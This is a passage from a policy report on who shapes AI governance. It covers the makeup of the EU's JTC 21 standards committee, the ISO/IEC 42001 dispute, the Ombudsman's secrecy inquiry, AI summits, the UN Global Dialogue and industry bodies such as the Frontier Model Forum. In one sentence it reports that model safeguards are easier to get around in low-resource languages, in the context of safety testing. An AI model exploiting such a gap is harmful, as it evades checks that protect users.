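Seven Commission officials are registered in JTC 21 as observers without a vote, five of them from the unit that supervises the AI Act. They explain the law to the experts and warn them early about problems, but they don't write the text. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the draft standards for the AI Act. They found faults in the standards' structure and scope, in how detailed the requirements were, and in how the standards fitted together.

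The Commission's main power is to refuse to cite a standard. Companies can still follow an uncited standard, but they gain no presumption of compliance from it. Even after citation, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

The power to reject a standard, however, gives the Commission less influence than drafting it would. The Commission may check whether a standard is clear and fits the law, but by its own account it may not interfere with the technical content if the standard meets these conditions. If two versions of a test would both satisfy the Act and one is much cheaper for companies, the committee chooses between them. The committee's composition therefore matters most for questions that the law leaves open, such as how much bias is tolerable in a hiring system.

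### Two counts of the same committee

The European Commission says that even JTC 21's internal platform shows only the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer. Two attempts to find out whom the members represent produced nearly opposite results.

| | Corporate Europe Observatory | JTC 21's own questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Late 2024 | Launched in March 2025 |
| People counted | 143 who appeared online, mostly on LinkedIn, as participants | Experts in the working groups who replied |
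| Companies and consultancies | 55% | Less than half |
| Everyone else | 45%, including 16% from universities and think tanks and 9% from civil society | More than half: civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" |
| Access to the results | Published, with a description of the method | On a platform that requires a login |

The treatment of consultants might explain the whole gap. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 54 people from companies, 24 from consultancies, 23 from universities and think tanks, and 13 from civil society, which leaves 29 others. If those 29 were all public officials or independent experts, the groups that made up more than half in the questionnaire would account for 65 of the 143 people on the committee, or 45%. If the 24 consultants also received the questionnaire and described themselves as independent, as self-employed advisers easily might,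 the figure would rise to 89 of the same 143, or 62%.

The two counts may also have missed different people. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, so the online search found at most about 70% of them. The search could well have overstated the share of consultants, because a consultant can win clients by mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn, while a civil servant gains little from it. Corporate Europe Observatory, however, saw no reason to think that some kinds of members were more likely than others to advertise their role. The questionnaire could be skewed the other way. A task group on inclusiveness, led by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), sent it out, and members who care about inclusiveness may have been keener to reply.

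The Commission acknowledged to Corporate Europe Observatory around the start of 2025 that industry was still the majority, but said civil society was better represented than in other safety standards. A year later, it cited the questionnaire to the Ombudsman but said it had no official statistics. It also defended industry's role, saying that the work requires technical expertise and that companies are the main users of the standards.

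Even if industry has a majority, few of its members appear to work for the large labs. Corporate Europe Observatory identified four current employees of Microsoft, two of Amazon and at least one of Google, together about 5% of its sample. Its article names nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. More than half of the corporate members worked for European companies in fields such as telecoms, medical devices and cybersecurity, and most of these companies had a single representative. The AI Act deals with general-purpose models mainly through a separate code of practice, so the labs have less at stake in JTC 21 than their size suggests.

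Neither count measures how active members are. An officer of one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there keep track of the work and at most five write the standards. With so few writers, a company with 3% of the members could write much of the text. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations, and the company hosted a JTC 21 plenary at its Dublin office in February 2024 with the Irish standards body. Amazon sponsored the Turin plenary that November. A head of delegation can't depart from the agreed national position but, according to one expert, can still sway a meeting by asking a question at the right moment or supporting a proposal halfheartedly.

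Counting heads would understate civil society's role, just as it would understate Microsoft's. The few people from non-profit groups were very active in the working groups and believed they were improving the protection of fundamental rights. A better measure would be how many comments each interest submitted and how many the committee accepted. Researchers have done something similar for the IETF's drafts, but CEN and CENELEC don't allow working documents to leave the bodies that take part.

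### How international drafts reach Europe

Much of the text JTC 21 discusses comes from SC 42, the international subcommittee. Under their agreements with ISO and IEC, the European bodies give appropriate priority to international work if it meets Europe's legal and market needs. By the end of 2023, 35% of CEN's standards and 81% of CENELEC's, across all subjects, were adopted directly from international ones. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, a progress chart from JTC 21's chair showed that more than a third of the AI standards under development were highly similar to ISO and IEC standards.

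Less is known about the members of SC 42 than about those of JTC 21. A vice president of Huawei's research arm chaired SC 42 at the time of the investigation, and employees of Huawei, Fujitsu and Nvidia led some of its working groups. Seven of the international standards on JTC 21's chart had a named editor, and six of these editors worked for companies, including two for Microsoft and one for IBM. People who had attended both committees said SC 42 was made up almost entirely of large technology companies. The only broader figures come from a 2004 study of ISO standards in general, in which industry and consultants made up half of participants and non-governmental organizations made up 3%. These figures are too old and too general to confirm the attendees' description of SC 42.

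An existing text gives its writers an advantage even on a committee where they are a minority. Suppose a European committee starts from an international standard with 100 clauses, and a consumer group objects to 40 of them. If the group only has time to prepare a case against ten, the other 30 will probably enter the European draft unchanged. If the committee had started with a blank page, someone would have had to win agreement for each of those 30 clauses.

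Few outsiders can get involved early enough to avoid this problem. The four stakeholder groups that the EU accredits have a right to take part in European standards work, but that right doesn't automatically extend to ISO and IEC. Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organization BEUC, told Corporate Europe Observatory that a group would need to double its resources to work at both levels. BEUC's *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) asked for enough public funding to cover international work as well.

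#### The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001

The dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organization, is the best test of SC 42's power over European standards. Large American technology companies wanted it to serve as the quality management standard for the AI Act, according to an expert who sat on both SC 42 and JTC 21. A Microsoft employee had edited the standard in SC 42 and was also the editor for the subject in JTC 21. Adopting it would have been convenient for companies that had already built their procedures around it.

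Critics objected that the standard covers organizations and their processes, while the AI Act regulates products, a difference pointed out by JTC 21's chair, Sebastian Hallensleben. They also objected that ISO's definition of "risk" covers risks to the organization, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. Under the ISO definition, a company that found its hiring software was rejecting disabled applicants could have weighed the harm to them against the profit it would lose by fixing the problem.

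JTC 21 eventually agreed to go through the text line by line, keep what fitted the Act and change the rest. The dispute delayed the work by more than a year. Some participants suspected that companies were stalling because they preferred to keep the subject at the international level, but Corporate Europe Observatory offers no proof of this. More generally, the Commission's Joint Research Centre found that reaching consensus on what new AI standards should cover had often been difficult and had led to delays.

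The European Commission agreed with the critics. It found "foundational differences" between ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act in the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system, and ruled the international standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management duty. JTC 21 wrote EN 18286 instead.

The companies that favored ISO/IEC 42001 therefore failed to get it accepted unchanged, despite their strong position in SC 42. The Act's definition of risk left little room for argument, and the Commission could refuse to cite a standard that ignored it. The companies may still have got much of what they wanted through the line-by-line comparison, depending on how much of the international text survived in EN 18286.

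The dispute also complicates the claim that more forums concentrate influence. Nobody in SC 42 challenged the definition of risk until people saw it in a regulatory setting at JTC 21, according to the expert who sat on both. A single international committee would probably have kept the definition. Everyone spent time and money on the second forum, but it had different members, who had a law to satisfy and found a problem that the first forum had missed.

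### What the EU's stakeholder groups can do

The EU tries to correct the imbalance by accrediting, under its law, one organization each to represent small businesses, consumers, workers and the environment. The four can join the discussions but have no vote. In February 2026 the European Commission, which funds them, described their roles in JTC 21 as follows.

| Organization | Represents | Average EU grant per year, for standards on all subjects | Role in JTC 21 |
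|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | Small and medium-sized businesses | €1.65 million | Convenes the working group responsible for quality management, risk management and conformity assessment |
| ANEC | Consumers | €1.37 million | Has experts in all working groups; co-chairs the inclusiveness task group |
| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | Environmental groups | €833,000 | Mostly monitors the work |
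| ETUC | Workers | €366,000 | Chairs the inclusiveness task group; active in several working groups |

The grants add up to about €4.2 million a year, less than half of what Meta alone spent on lobbying in Brussels in 2025. They cover standards for every kind of product, so only part of the money goes to AI. A 2025 Commission evaluation found that the grants cover most of the groups' costs, and they have grown since 2015 as more laws came to rely on standards. But an organization's costs depend on how much it tries to do. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC told Corporate Europe Observatory that collecting members' feedback on standards while attending meetings is a full-time job there. A group that could afford one such person might report that the EU had covered its costs and still be unable to follow half of the drafts.

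A small-business organization holds the post of convenor for several of the most important standards, which means it judges when the working group has reached consensus. This is evidence that large technology companies do not control the committee. The EU has also paid for separate projects to help civil society and small firms take part. Other non-profit groups, including the children's rights organization 5Rights and Algorithm Audit, participate actively although they are not among the four accredited organizations.

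Small businesses may agree with consumer groups that a standard shouldn't favor companies with large legal departments, but still side with those companies against a costly test. ETUC and ANEC hold their posts in a task group that deals with who participates, not with what the standards require. ANEC has contributed to EN 18286 "from the beginning", according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). This shows that ANEC took part and probably voiced its views, but not that it influenced the standard.

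Better representation might not stop committees from writing standards that prescribe procedures rather than results, because the members of a perfectly balanced committee could still believe that standards should describe processes. In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute described JTC 21's standards as oriented toward procedure and documentation. EN 18286 fits that description, since it sets requirements for how a company organizes its work. Shrishak gave the example of a company that follows every prescribed step to detect bias in its data and still sells a system that discriminates. The Ada Lovelace Institute proposed that the Commission write its own "common specifications" where standards fell short on safety or fundamental rights, and that a new benchmarking institute take up questions that JTC 21 avoided or answered badly.

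### The Ombudsman's inquiry into secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, arguing that people should be able to see who writes harmonised standards. The group based this argument on two rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, which held in 2016 that these standards are part of EU law and found in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The group asked the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents.

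The European Commission (2025) had earlier told the group that it was not responsible for the content of the standards or for how the standards bodies produce them. In its reply to the Ombudsman, however, it accepted that it must monitor the process in detail and check the result, but it rejected most of the demands for disclosure. It argued that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited in the Official Journal, so the Court's ruling on access doesn't extend to drafts and minutes. It also argued that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

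The Commission also opposed applying the rules for its own expert groups to the standards committees. Those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude anyone who works for an AI provider and deprive the committees of technical knowledge. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but it is weak against disclosure, since a Microsoft engineer could name her employer and still take part. On disclosure, the Commission said only that someone would have to assess the effect on the business model of CEN and CENELEC. The IETF is far more open, but it gives its standards away and so doesn't have to protect sales.

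The code of conduct restricts participants from revealing one another's identity or affiliation. The restriction covers only people who use information that isn't in the official minutes, and it allows disclosure with consent. Corporate Europe Observatory left out these limits when it quoted the rule, but the European Commission cited the full sentence. Even so, one participant from a non-profit group understood the rules to forbid any discussion of who was on the committee. CEN and CENELEC have been more open about AI than usual, with a public website for JTC 21 and the inclusiveness newsletter that ETUC coordinates, which had about 500 subscribers.

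In April 2026 the Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to the Commission that its reply had clarified how it monitors the work and tries to include more people. According to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), the main open question was whether the public interest in finished standards also extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants, on which the Court had not ruled. Anjinho asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to require more openness from the standards bodies.

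The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, reviewed the substance of standards before approving them, and was working to increase civil society's participation. She also encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies' procedures more transparent, and suggested how.

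The Ombudsman cleared the Commission of misconduct, but her decision doesn't establish that JTC 21 has a balance of interests. She supervises EU institutions and has no authority over CEN and CENELEC, which are private organizations, and her suggestions aren't binding. If the Commission persuades the standards bodies to publish affiliations, researchers could tell which of the two counts is more accurate, but they would still need the names of the consultants' clients to assess the balance of interests.

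The rules may soon change for other reasons. In October 2026 the Commission proposed cutting the average time to make a European standard from six years to four, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). The proposal is meant to help more small firms take part and would clarify when the Commission can fall back on common specifications. It would also let other standards organizations contribute and allow wider use of outside technical specifications under certain conditions. Faster work could help a group whose grant lasts three years, but it could also leave less time to consult members. If specifications from many more organizations can support compliance with EU law, companies will have more choice about where to write them, which will leave everyone else with more organizations to monitor.

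## Who is heard at AI summits, UN meetings and the network of safety institutes

Standards committees have written rules on who may comment and who may vote. Organizers of summits and UN meetings more often promise inclusion, which can mean anything from attending to helping draft the text. Here, a group counts as included in a forum if it can take part at each stage where the outcome is still open: choosing the topics, discussing them and writing the text. An included group can still lack influence over the result, since it may help draft the text but lose every argument about what it should say.

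The United Nations' *FAQ* defines inclusion differently for the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, as "a genuine opportunity to contribute to the discussions" and to see the contributions reflected in the outcomes. This definition leaves out the choice of topics. Organizers also can't meet it for everyone, since two groups with opposite aims can't both find their views in the same text.

A group that speaks on panels but has no part in the agenda or the text is hard to classify. Suppose the director of a digital rights group speaks at a summit. The host chose her panel's subject months ago, and diplomats are finishing the declaration in another building. She has access and presence, and she has voice if any of the diplomats hear what she said. Her group still isn't included, because two of the three stages took place without it. It might still have influence if a diplomat likes her wording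 and copies it. A host can also appoint a group to a steering committee and ignore its advice, in which case the group is included but has no influence. Inclusion improves a group's chances of influence but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

| Process | Who chose the topics | Who could attend | Who wrote the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Delhi summit (February 2026) | The Indian government, which also set up working groups | The general public, with some exceptions | Governments |
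| UN Global Dialogue (July 2026) | The UN General Assembly, then two co-chairs after consultations | States, and stakeholders that registered | The two co-chairs |
| Council of Europe AI treaty (2022–2024) | States, after preparatory work to which civil society contributed | States, with observers in plenary sessions | States, mostly in closed groups |

### The summits from Bletchley to New Delhi

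*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) argues that civil society groups are increasingly invited to speak at AI summits but usually have little part in setting the agenda or making decisions, which it calls a "participation paradox". Hickok, Mohan and their two colleagues work either at the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, academics and human rights groups, or at a research center of National Law University Delhi. They also organized an event at the New Delhi summit, so they know the process first-hand and have an interest in opening it further.

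The first three summits dealt mainly with the risks of the most advanced models, safety research, networks for safety work and AI in the public interest. Civil society had only a limited role at Bletchley. For the Paris summit, France used working groups and a steering committee drawn from several sectors. Their impact varied, and the organizers restricted access to the main event. India's government opened its summit further by forming working groups and expert groups, accrediting other organizations' events, putting some civil society sessions on the main program and admitting the general public.

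More than half a million people attended the summit in New Delhi in person, according to Indian government figures that the South Centre cites, and more than a hundred countries and international organizations sent delegations. But the organizers did not admit civil society on the day that Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke and heads of state and senior executives attended. For Hickok and colleagues, the lasting image of the summit was Modi holding hands with the chief executives of mostly American technology companies.

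This weakens the case for P4, the premise that capacity decides who is present where decisions are made. A rights group with ten more employees and a larger travel budget would still have been outside that day, and the executives didn't need a large policy team to get in. P4 still holds in a narrow sense, because capacity as defined earlier includes standing, but the staff time and money needed to follow many forums had little to do with who got in. The host would have had the same power over the guest list if this had been the only AI forum in the world.

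The South Centre describes the summit much more favorably. It says the summit let stakeholders offer their own perspectives on the global agenda and produced a declaration that identifies the main priorities of developing countries. It also says that working groups made recommendations that fed into several separate documents, and that the declaration took note of these documents. They include a charter on wider access to basic AI resources and a framework for a "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of technical tools, benchmarks and good practices. Taking note of a document is weaker than adopting it, but it gives supporters something to cite later.

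Hickok and colleagues accept that the summit moved the discussion toward developing countries' needs, but argue that the broader participation did little to connect civil society and academic discussions to the decisions. They also criticize the declaration for not addressing human rights or creating a way to track whether governments and companies keep their voluntary commitments.

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different groups of outsiders. The South Centre looks mainly at whether the text reflects developing countries' concerns, while Hickok and colleagues look at whether anyone outside government and business helped write it. A summit can do well by the first test and badly by the second. Giving developing countries more influence can also conflict with including people outside government. During preparations for the UN Dialogue, the Group of 77 and China, the main negotiating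 bloc of developing countries, repeated that the process should keep a strong intergovernmental focus.

### A different host each time

The summits have no secretariat, no common rules and no open procedure for choosing the next host. Switzerland was confirmed as the 2027 host only at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The United Arab Emirates had announced that it would co-host in 2027 and host in 2028, but nobody had confirmed this when Hickok and colleagues wrote in March 2026.

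Governments and large companies can adjust to a late decision, but a small organization often has to say in a grant application where it will travel and why. An organization in Nairobi applying in late 2025 for three years of funding, for example, would not have been able to name the 2027 summit's city, date or theme, and might have had to leave the trip out of its budget. Hickok and colleagues add that a new host may drop the previous one's priorities. A group that spent a year getting a subject onto the agenda may have to start again with officials unfamiliar with it.

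The next summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) reports two priorities: AI as a source of innovation, well-being and social progress, and the conditions for developing and using it responsibly. The Swiss government expects to spend nearly 6 million francs on organizing the summit. Fabiola Gianotti, who led the particle physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, is in charge of carrying out the government's plans.

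Switzerland has also ruled that sponsors may not influence the summit's strategic direction, official agenda or political results. The rule addresses one way a rich company could buy influence, but the host can still consult the same company for its expertise, and the rule gives civil society no role in the agenda or the text. The government has begun to label preparatory events "Road to Geneva". One was a meeting in Lausanne of the region's digital trust sector, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). As with India's accredited events, other organizations can do much of the work, but the host decides which of them to recognize.

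Swiss officials have publicly set themselves a high standard for participation. At the UN Dialogue in July 2026, the environment minister, Albert Rösti, asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). He was speaking for the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of about 40 countries that Switzerland chairs this year, and said the UN should set an example in its own practices, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). His department leads the preparations for the summit. Two days later, the Swiss foreign ministry and UNESCO said that participation "cannot be an afterthought", according to the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

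Location will matter as much as procedure for some groups. Hickok and colleagues think fewer people from developing countries may come to Geneva than to New Delhi without a dedicated effort to bring them. The second UN Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, seven weeks before the Geneva summit. To attend both, an organization in Dhaka or Lima will need two intercontinental trips and probably two visas within two months.

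### The first UN Global Dialogue

Sources differ on how many people attended the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN reports over 3,000 participants, with delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organizations. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, and the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) gives some 2,200 from over 100 countries. Some of these figures may count registrations and others actual attendees. The UN's 163 countries would be more than double the 75 that had joined at least one of the seven earlier initiatives counted by the UN advisory body.

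The formal invitation from the United Nations (2026) to stakeholders is dated 20 May, less than seven weeks before the meeting, and registration closed on 25 June, although the date and place had been known for longer. Anyone who needed a visa and a sponsor for the airfare had to arrange both in those weeks. The ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and Slovakia's foreign ministry gave money or other help so that selected participants from developing countries could attend.

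The UN did reduce the travel cost of attending several forums by holding the Dialogue alongside two other Geneva meetings, the AI for Good summit and the yearly forum of the World Summit on the Information Society, so one flight could cover all three. This weakens P2, the premise that each forum has a roughly fixed cost. But AI for Good required separate registration and began on the Dialogue's second day. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the Dialogue's sessions on safety and on human rights at the same time that morning. Although the UN says it designed the program to support smaller delegations, a one-person delegation had to choose between the two subjects that most civil society groups working on AI safety would want to follow.

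#### Who got the floor

With so many participants, most could not speak. If 163 delegations and 1,000 organizations had each spoken for two minutes, the statements would have lasted about 39 hours.

The rules for speaking depended on the session. Governments had their own plenary, spread over both days because the list of speakers was long. The program in the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* lists an hour and a half for it on the second afternoon, followed by a multistakeholder plenary of the same length that also had a high-level governmental segment. Raman Jit Singh Chima gave a keynote there for the Association for Progressive Communications, a civil society network. He said he felt uneasy that people still working to get digital governance right were under pressure to move on to AI governance (APC, 2026).

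The four thematic sessions were more balanced. A government representative and a stakeholder co-chaired each one. A minister from Gabon and the co-founder of the AI company Yellow.ai chaired the session on AI's opportunities. Speakers from the floor signed up beforehand, and the microphone switched off when their time ran out. States and stakeholders were to alternate, which reserved half of the turns for stakeholders as a whole. But if every delegation and organization had signed up, each state would have had about six times an organization's chance of speaking.

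The transcript of that session, the United Nations' *AI opportunities and implications*, records statements from five states and three stakeholders in the first round. The stakeholders were a company director who sits on a UN data working group, the co-founder of AI Safety Asia, and the technology policy director of the standards organization IEEE. Two more stakeholders did not come forward when the chair called them, so stakeholders got less than the equal share of time the rule gave them. The time limit was strict for governments too. Finland's representative ran out of time on the second of three points, and Iran's on the last of five proposals.

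None of the three stakeholders came from a large lab. But Estonia's president told the same session that his country was too small to build its own AI platform for schools and had worked with OpenAI and Google instead. A government that depends on the labs for such services may hesitate to support rules the labs dislike, even if the chair divides speaking time fairly.

#### What participants asked for

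People and organizations sent 1,532 written submissions before the meeting. ITU reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety higher. Many governments wanted access to AI and the skills to govern it more than they wanted new limits on it. UN bodies already run 623 initiatives to build AI capacity, and only 87 of them involve more than one UN body. A ministry looking for help therefore has to sort through many separate programs, as it already does with governance forums.

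EJIL: Talk! found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly referred to human rights in their statements, while Türkiye, Japan and the Group of 77 and China did not mention them. Universal access to AI was the most common theme and looked most likely to lead to commitments. Russia welcomed the move away from "semi-closed consultations among a narrow group of states and their monopolies", and asked the co-chairs to include a statement by a group of like-minded countries in their summary.

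Five civil society coalitions and projects later published a joint report. They wanted bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design and some other uses of AI, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. Many of their other requests were about procedure. They asked the UN to confirm speakers at least two weeks ahead, help with visas and give people who don't get to speak another way to contribute. They also asked that speaking slots for developing countries go to civil society as well as governments.

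The Global Network Initiative and its partners held a meeting of 180 people in Geneva the day after the Dialogue. Seventy came from civil society, 19 from governments and 17 from industry. Discussion groups concluded that the UN had created places to exchange views but had not made clear how stakeholders' input shapes the outcome. The participants had the money and contacts to be in Geneva that week, so this conclusion is hard to dismiss as the view of people who were left out.

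#### What the Dialogue could decide

The UN says the Dialogue is "not a negotiating forum" and ends with a co-chairs' summary so that every country can take part on an equal footing. A small state can speak freely when there is no treaty text for it to sign or for lawyers to check.

Two co-chairs write the forum's summary. In 2026 they were the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, and in 2027 they will be those of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Three of these four countries are small, which is the opposite of what one would expect if a new forum simply gave more power to the already powerful. But the summary records only the co-chairs' own observations, and no government or company has to act on it.

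### The scientific panel's forty members

The General Assembly approved the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to the South Centre. The other 72 member states did not vote. In such a vote, states consider the list as a whole, so a state that objects to a few people has to weigh them against everyone else on it. Whoever draws up the list therefore has more say over who sits on the panel than most of the governments that vote.

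The members serve in a personal capacity. Some are technical AI experts, some have worked on applied AI, safety or infrastructure, and some have worked on policy, ethics and AI's effects. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected the journalist Maria Ressa of the Philippines and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio of Canada as co-chairs.

Inclusion is a poor standard for such a panel, because its members are supposed to give their own scientific judgment, not represent anyone. But they can still affect what others discuss. Finland built its statement around their preliminary report, including a warning that a few companies control most AI chips and models, and IEEE's representative drew on it for nearly every point. The panel wrote the report in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). It came out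 on 1 July, five days before the Dialogue, so a small organization that wanted to challenge it in Geneva had less than a week to study it.

### Who is missing from the network of safety institutes

The network of safety institutes is far more selective. Its ten members cover 35 countries if every EU state is counted, which leaves out 158 of the UN's 193 members. It has no members from Latin America, the Middle East or South Asia, and its only African member is Kenya. India is not a member, although it hosted the summit with the largest attendance.

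A member country can contribute to a joint test only if its institute can get access to the model, often from the company that built it, and pay for the computing power. Its staff then have to run the same test as their counterparts abroad and work out why the results differ. Much of this depends on the labs' cooperation, which the next section covers, and the rest requires specialists whom most governments don't employ. AI Safety Asia trains public officials in Southeast Asia, including senior Indonesian civil servants, and its co-founder told the Dialogue that they need practice in buying and evaluating AI systems. This training helps them choose AI systems carefully, but it doesn't prepare them to test an unreleased model.

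Countries without a strong AI industry could still contribute native speakers of languages with little training data, whom the present members may lack. The Global Network Initiative reports that participants in a session on safety in developing countries, held at the July meeting in Geneva, heard that a model's safeguards are much easier to get around in these languages. An institute that tests mainly in English could miss this weakness. Native speakers could find it on a fairly modest budget if they had access to the model and a technical partner.

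The network's membership matters more if countries outside it adopt its methods. IEEE's representative, citing the scientific panel, told the Dialogue that developers now define their own risk thresholds without standardized evaluation or outside verification. If the institutes fill that gap, their methods may become the usual way to test models everywhere, including in countries that had no say in them. Participants in Geneva asked for a safety system that does not concentrate expertise and resources in the West. Two attempts at an alternative are at an early stage. The Trusted AI Commons from New Delhi could give outsiders tools and benchmarks, and the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI is preparing its own safety report for the 2027 summit. Both would also add to what small organizations have to follow.

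### Whether wider attendance changed any text

Only the New Delhi declaration and the co-chairs' summary allow even a rough test of whether wider attendance had an effect.

The New Delhi declaration concentrated on access to AI resources, national sovereignty and development, which had been less prominent at the first three summits. India, as host, chose these themes before the half million visitors arrived. It could probably have obtained a similar declaration from a meeting of a few hundred officials, so the change is better evidence of the host's influence than of any influence gained by attending.

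The UN summary is easier to examine because the General Assembly had fixed seven themes in August 2025, almost a year before anyone took the floor. The co-chairs identified four areas of emerging agreement, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out. (ODET is the UN's office for digital and emerging technologies.)

| Request or priority | Where it came from | In the four areas of agreement? |
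|---|---|---|
| Capacity-building | Governments' first priority in the written submissions | Yes, in two of the four |
| Human rights | The EU and others; civil society; already a theme in 2025 | Yes |
| Protection of children | The UN Secretary-General; IEEE and others | Yes, singled out under human rights |
| Safety as a subject of its own | Ranked higher by most non-governmental groups; already a theme in 2025 | No |
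| Bans on particular uses of AI | Civil society coalitions | No |
| Environmental effects | A UN Environment Programme official | No |

Governments got their first priority, while the safety concerns of most other groups appear only indirectly. This may be because governments count for more than stakeholders even in an open meeting. It could also reflect the co-chairs' search for points of agreement, since hardly any government objects to training and infrastructure, while a ban on a particular use of AI has opponents.

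The official from the UN Environment Programme pointed out at the start of a session that the 2025 resolution's list of AI's implications left out the environment, and one of the session's co-chairs then treated it as a main topic. But the co-chairs' first area of agreement repeats the resolution's six implications in the same order (social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical), still without the environment. The official had asked for a place on next year's agenda, so she may still succeed.

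The emphasis on children is the change most likely to be real, because the seven themes of 2025 did not mention them. But António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had made children's safety a priority in his opening speech and announced a pledge on it, so the wording may have come more from him than from the 3,000 people in the audience.

### The case for smaller groups

Some people reply that broad meetings are unlikely to produce results. In CIVICUS's *Powerful states view AI governance as a tool*, Federica Marconi of Italy's Institute of International Affairs supports a larger role for civil society but observes that rivalry and basic differences among states often delay multilateral talks and limit what they achieve. In their Geneva statements, some governments based AI policy on human rights while others never mentioned them, and a text that all 163 delegations had to approve would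 have needed the consent of both groups. Ten institutes that already test models can agree on a technical method much faster.

The Council of Europe's AI treaty seems to support this reply. By the definition used here, civil society was included in the preparatory work and excluded once states negotiated the binding text in closed groups. No other forum in this report has produced a treaty. Civil society coalitions themselves now recommend the Council of Europe's treaty, in their report on the UN Dialogue, as a framework on which governments should converge.

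It is harder to say that closed drafting made the treaty succeed. States may close negotiations only when the text will bind them, in which case the high stakes explain both the secrecy and the legal force. The coalitions' support isn't proof either, since they may prefer this treaty to none and still believe that a more open process would have made it stronger.

Even if small groups work better, that would justify limiting the number of drafters but not choosing only officials and executives. A drafting group of ten could include two people from non-profits, and each would have far more time to speak than anyone had in Geneva.

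## Forums run by AI companies or built around them

Some of the meetings that shape AI safety rules are closed to almost everyone except the companies that build the models and the officials who deal with those companies. A company has privileged access to a forum when it is admitted because it owns the models or because the rules will apply to it. Other organizations can't get this access by hiring more staff or preparing better.

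Privileged access is easily confused with expertise because the same people often have both. Suppose a government invites an engineer from a lab to explain how a new model behaves in long conversations, and a month later she leaves to teach at a university. If the government keeps inviting her, it wanted her expertise, but if it invites her successor at the lab, it was giving the seat to the company. This test is imperfect because much of her expertise comes from working on a model that nobody outside the lab can examine, so it also depended on the company and will soon be out of date.

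A regulator is captured when it serves the companies it regulates instead of the public. Privileged access can lead to capture, but a regulator may meet companies every week and still decide against them. It could also be captured without any meetings, for example if its officials hope to work for the companies later. A guest list can therefore prove privileged access, but proving capture requires evidence about the regulator's decisions and the reasons for them.

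### The industry's own bodies

The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that develop highly capable models. Applicants must also show a commitment to safety and contribute to the Forum's work, which the member companies fund. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The Forum publishes briefs and technical reports on subjects such as testing models for biological risks. Anyone can read these, and the Forum consults outside researchers, but universities and consumer groups can't become members.

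The Forum may now also have a semi-official role. According to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026), the American government's AI task force will communicate with six large AI companies through the Forum instead of separately. Only three of the six, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, helped found the Forum. If the report is right, an association its members created for their own purposes has become a channel to the government, and outside groups can't join to find out what is communicated through it.

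Ideas from the companies have also reached official texts without passing through the Forum. In 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework, a document in which a company sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish such frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. In 2025 the EU's code of practice and a Californian law both called for safety frameworks. By then the companies had largely settled what a framework looks like. The non-profit now called METR, which tests AI models, had helped to develop the idea, so in this case an outside group with the right expertise influenced the rules through the companies.

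The Partnership on AI is more open. Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded it in 2016, and it soon admitted non-profits and universities. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed the companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now could already take part, so better access would not have solved its problem.

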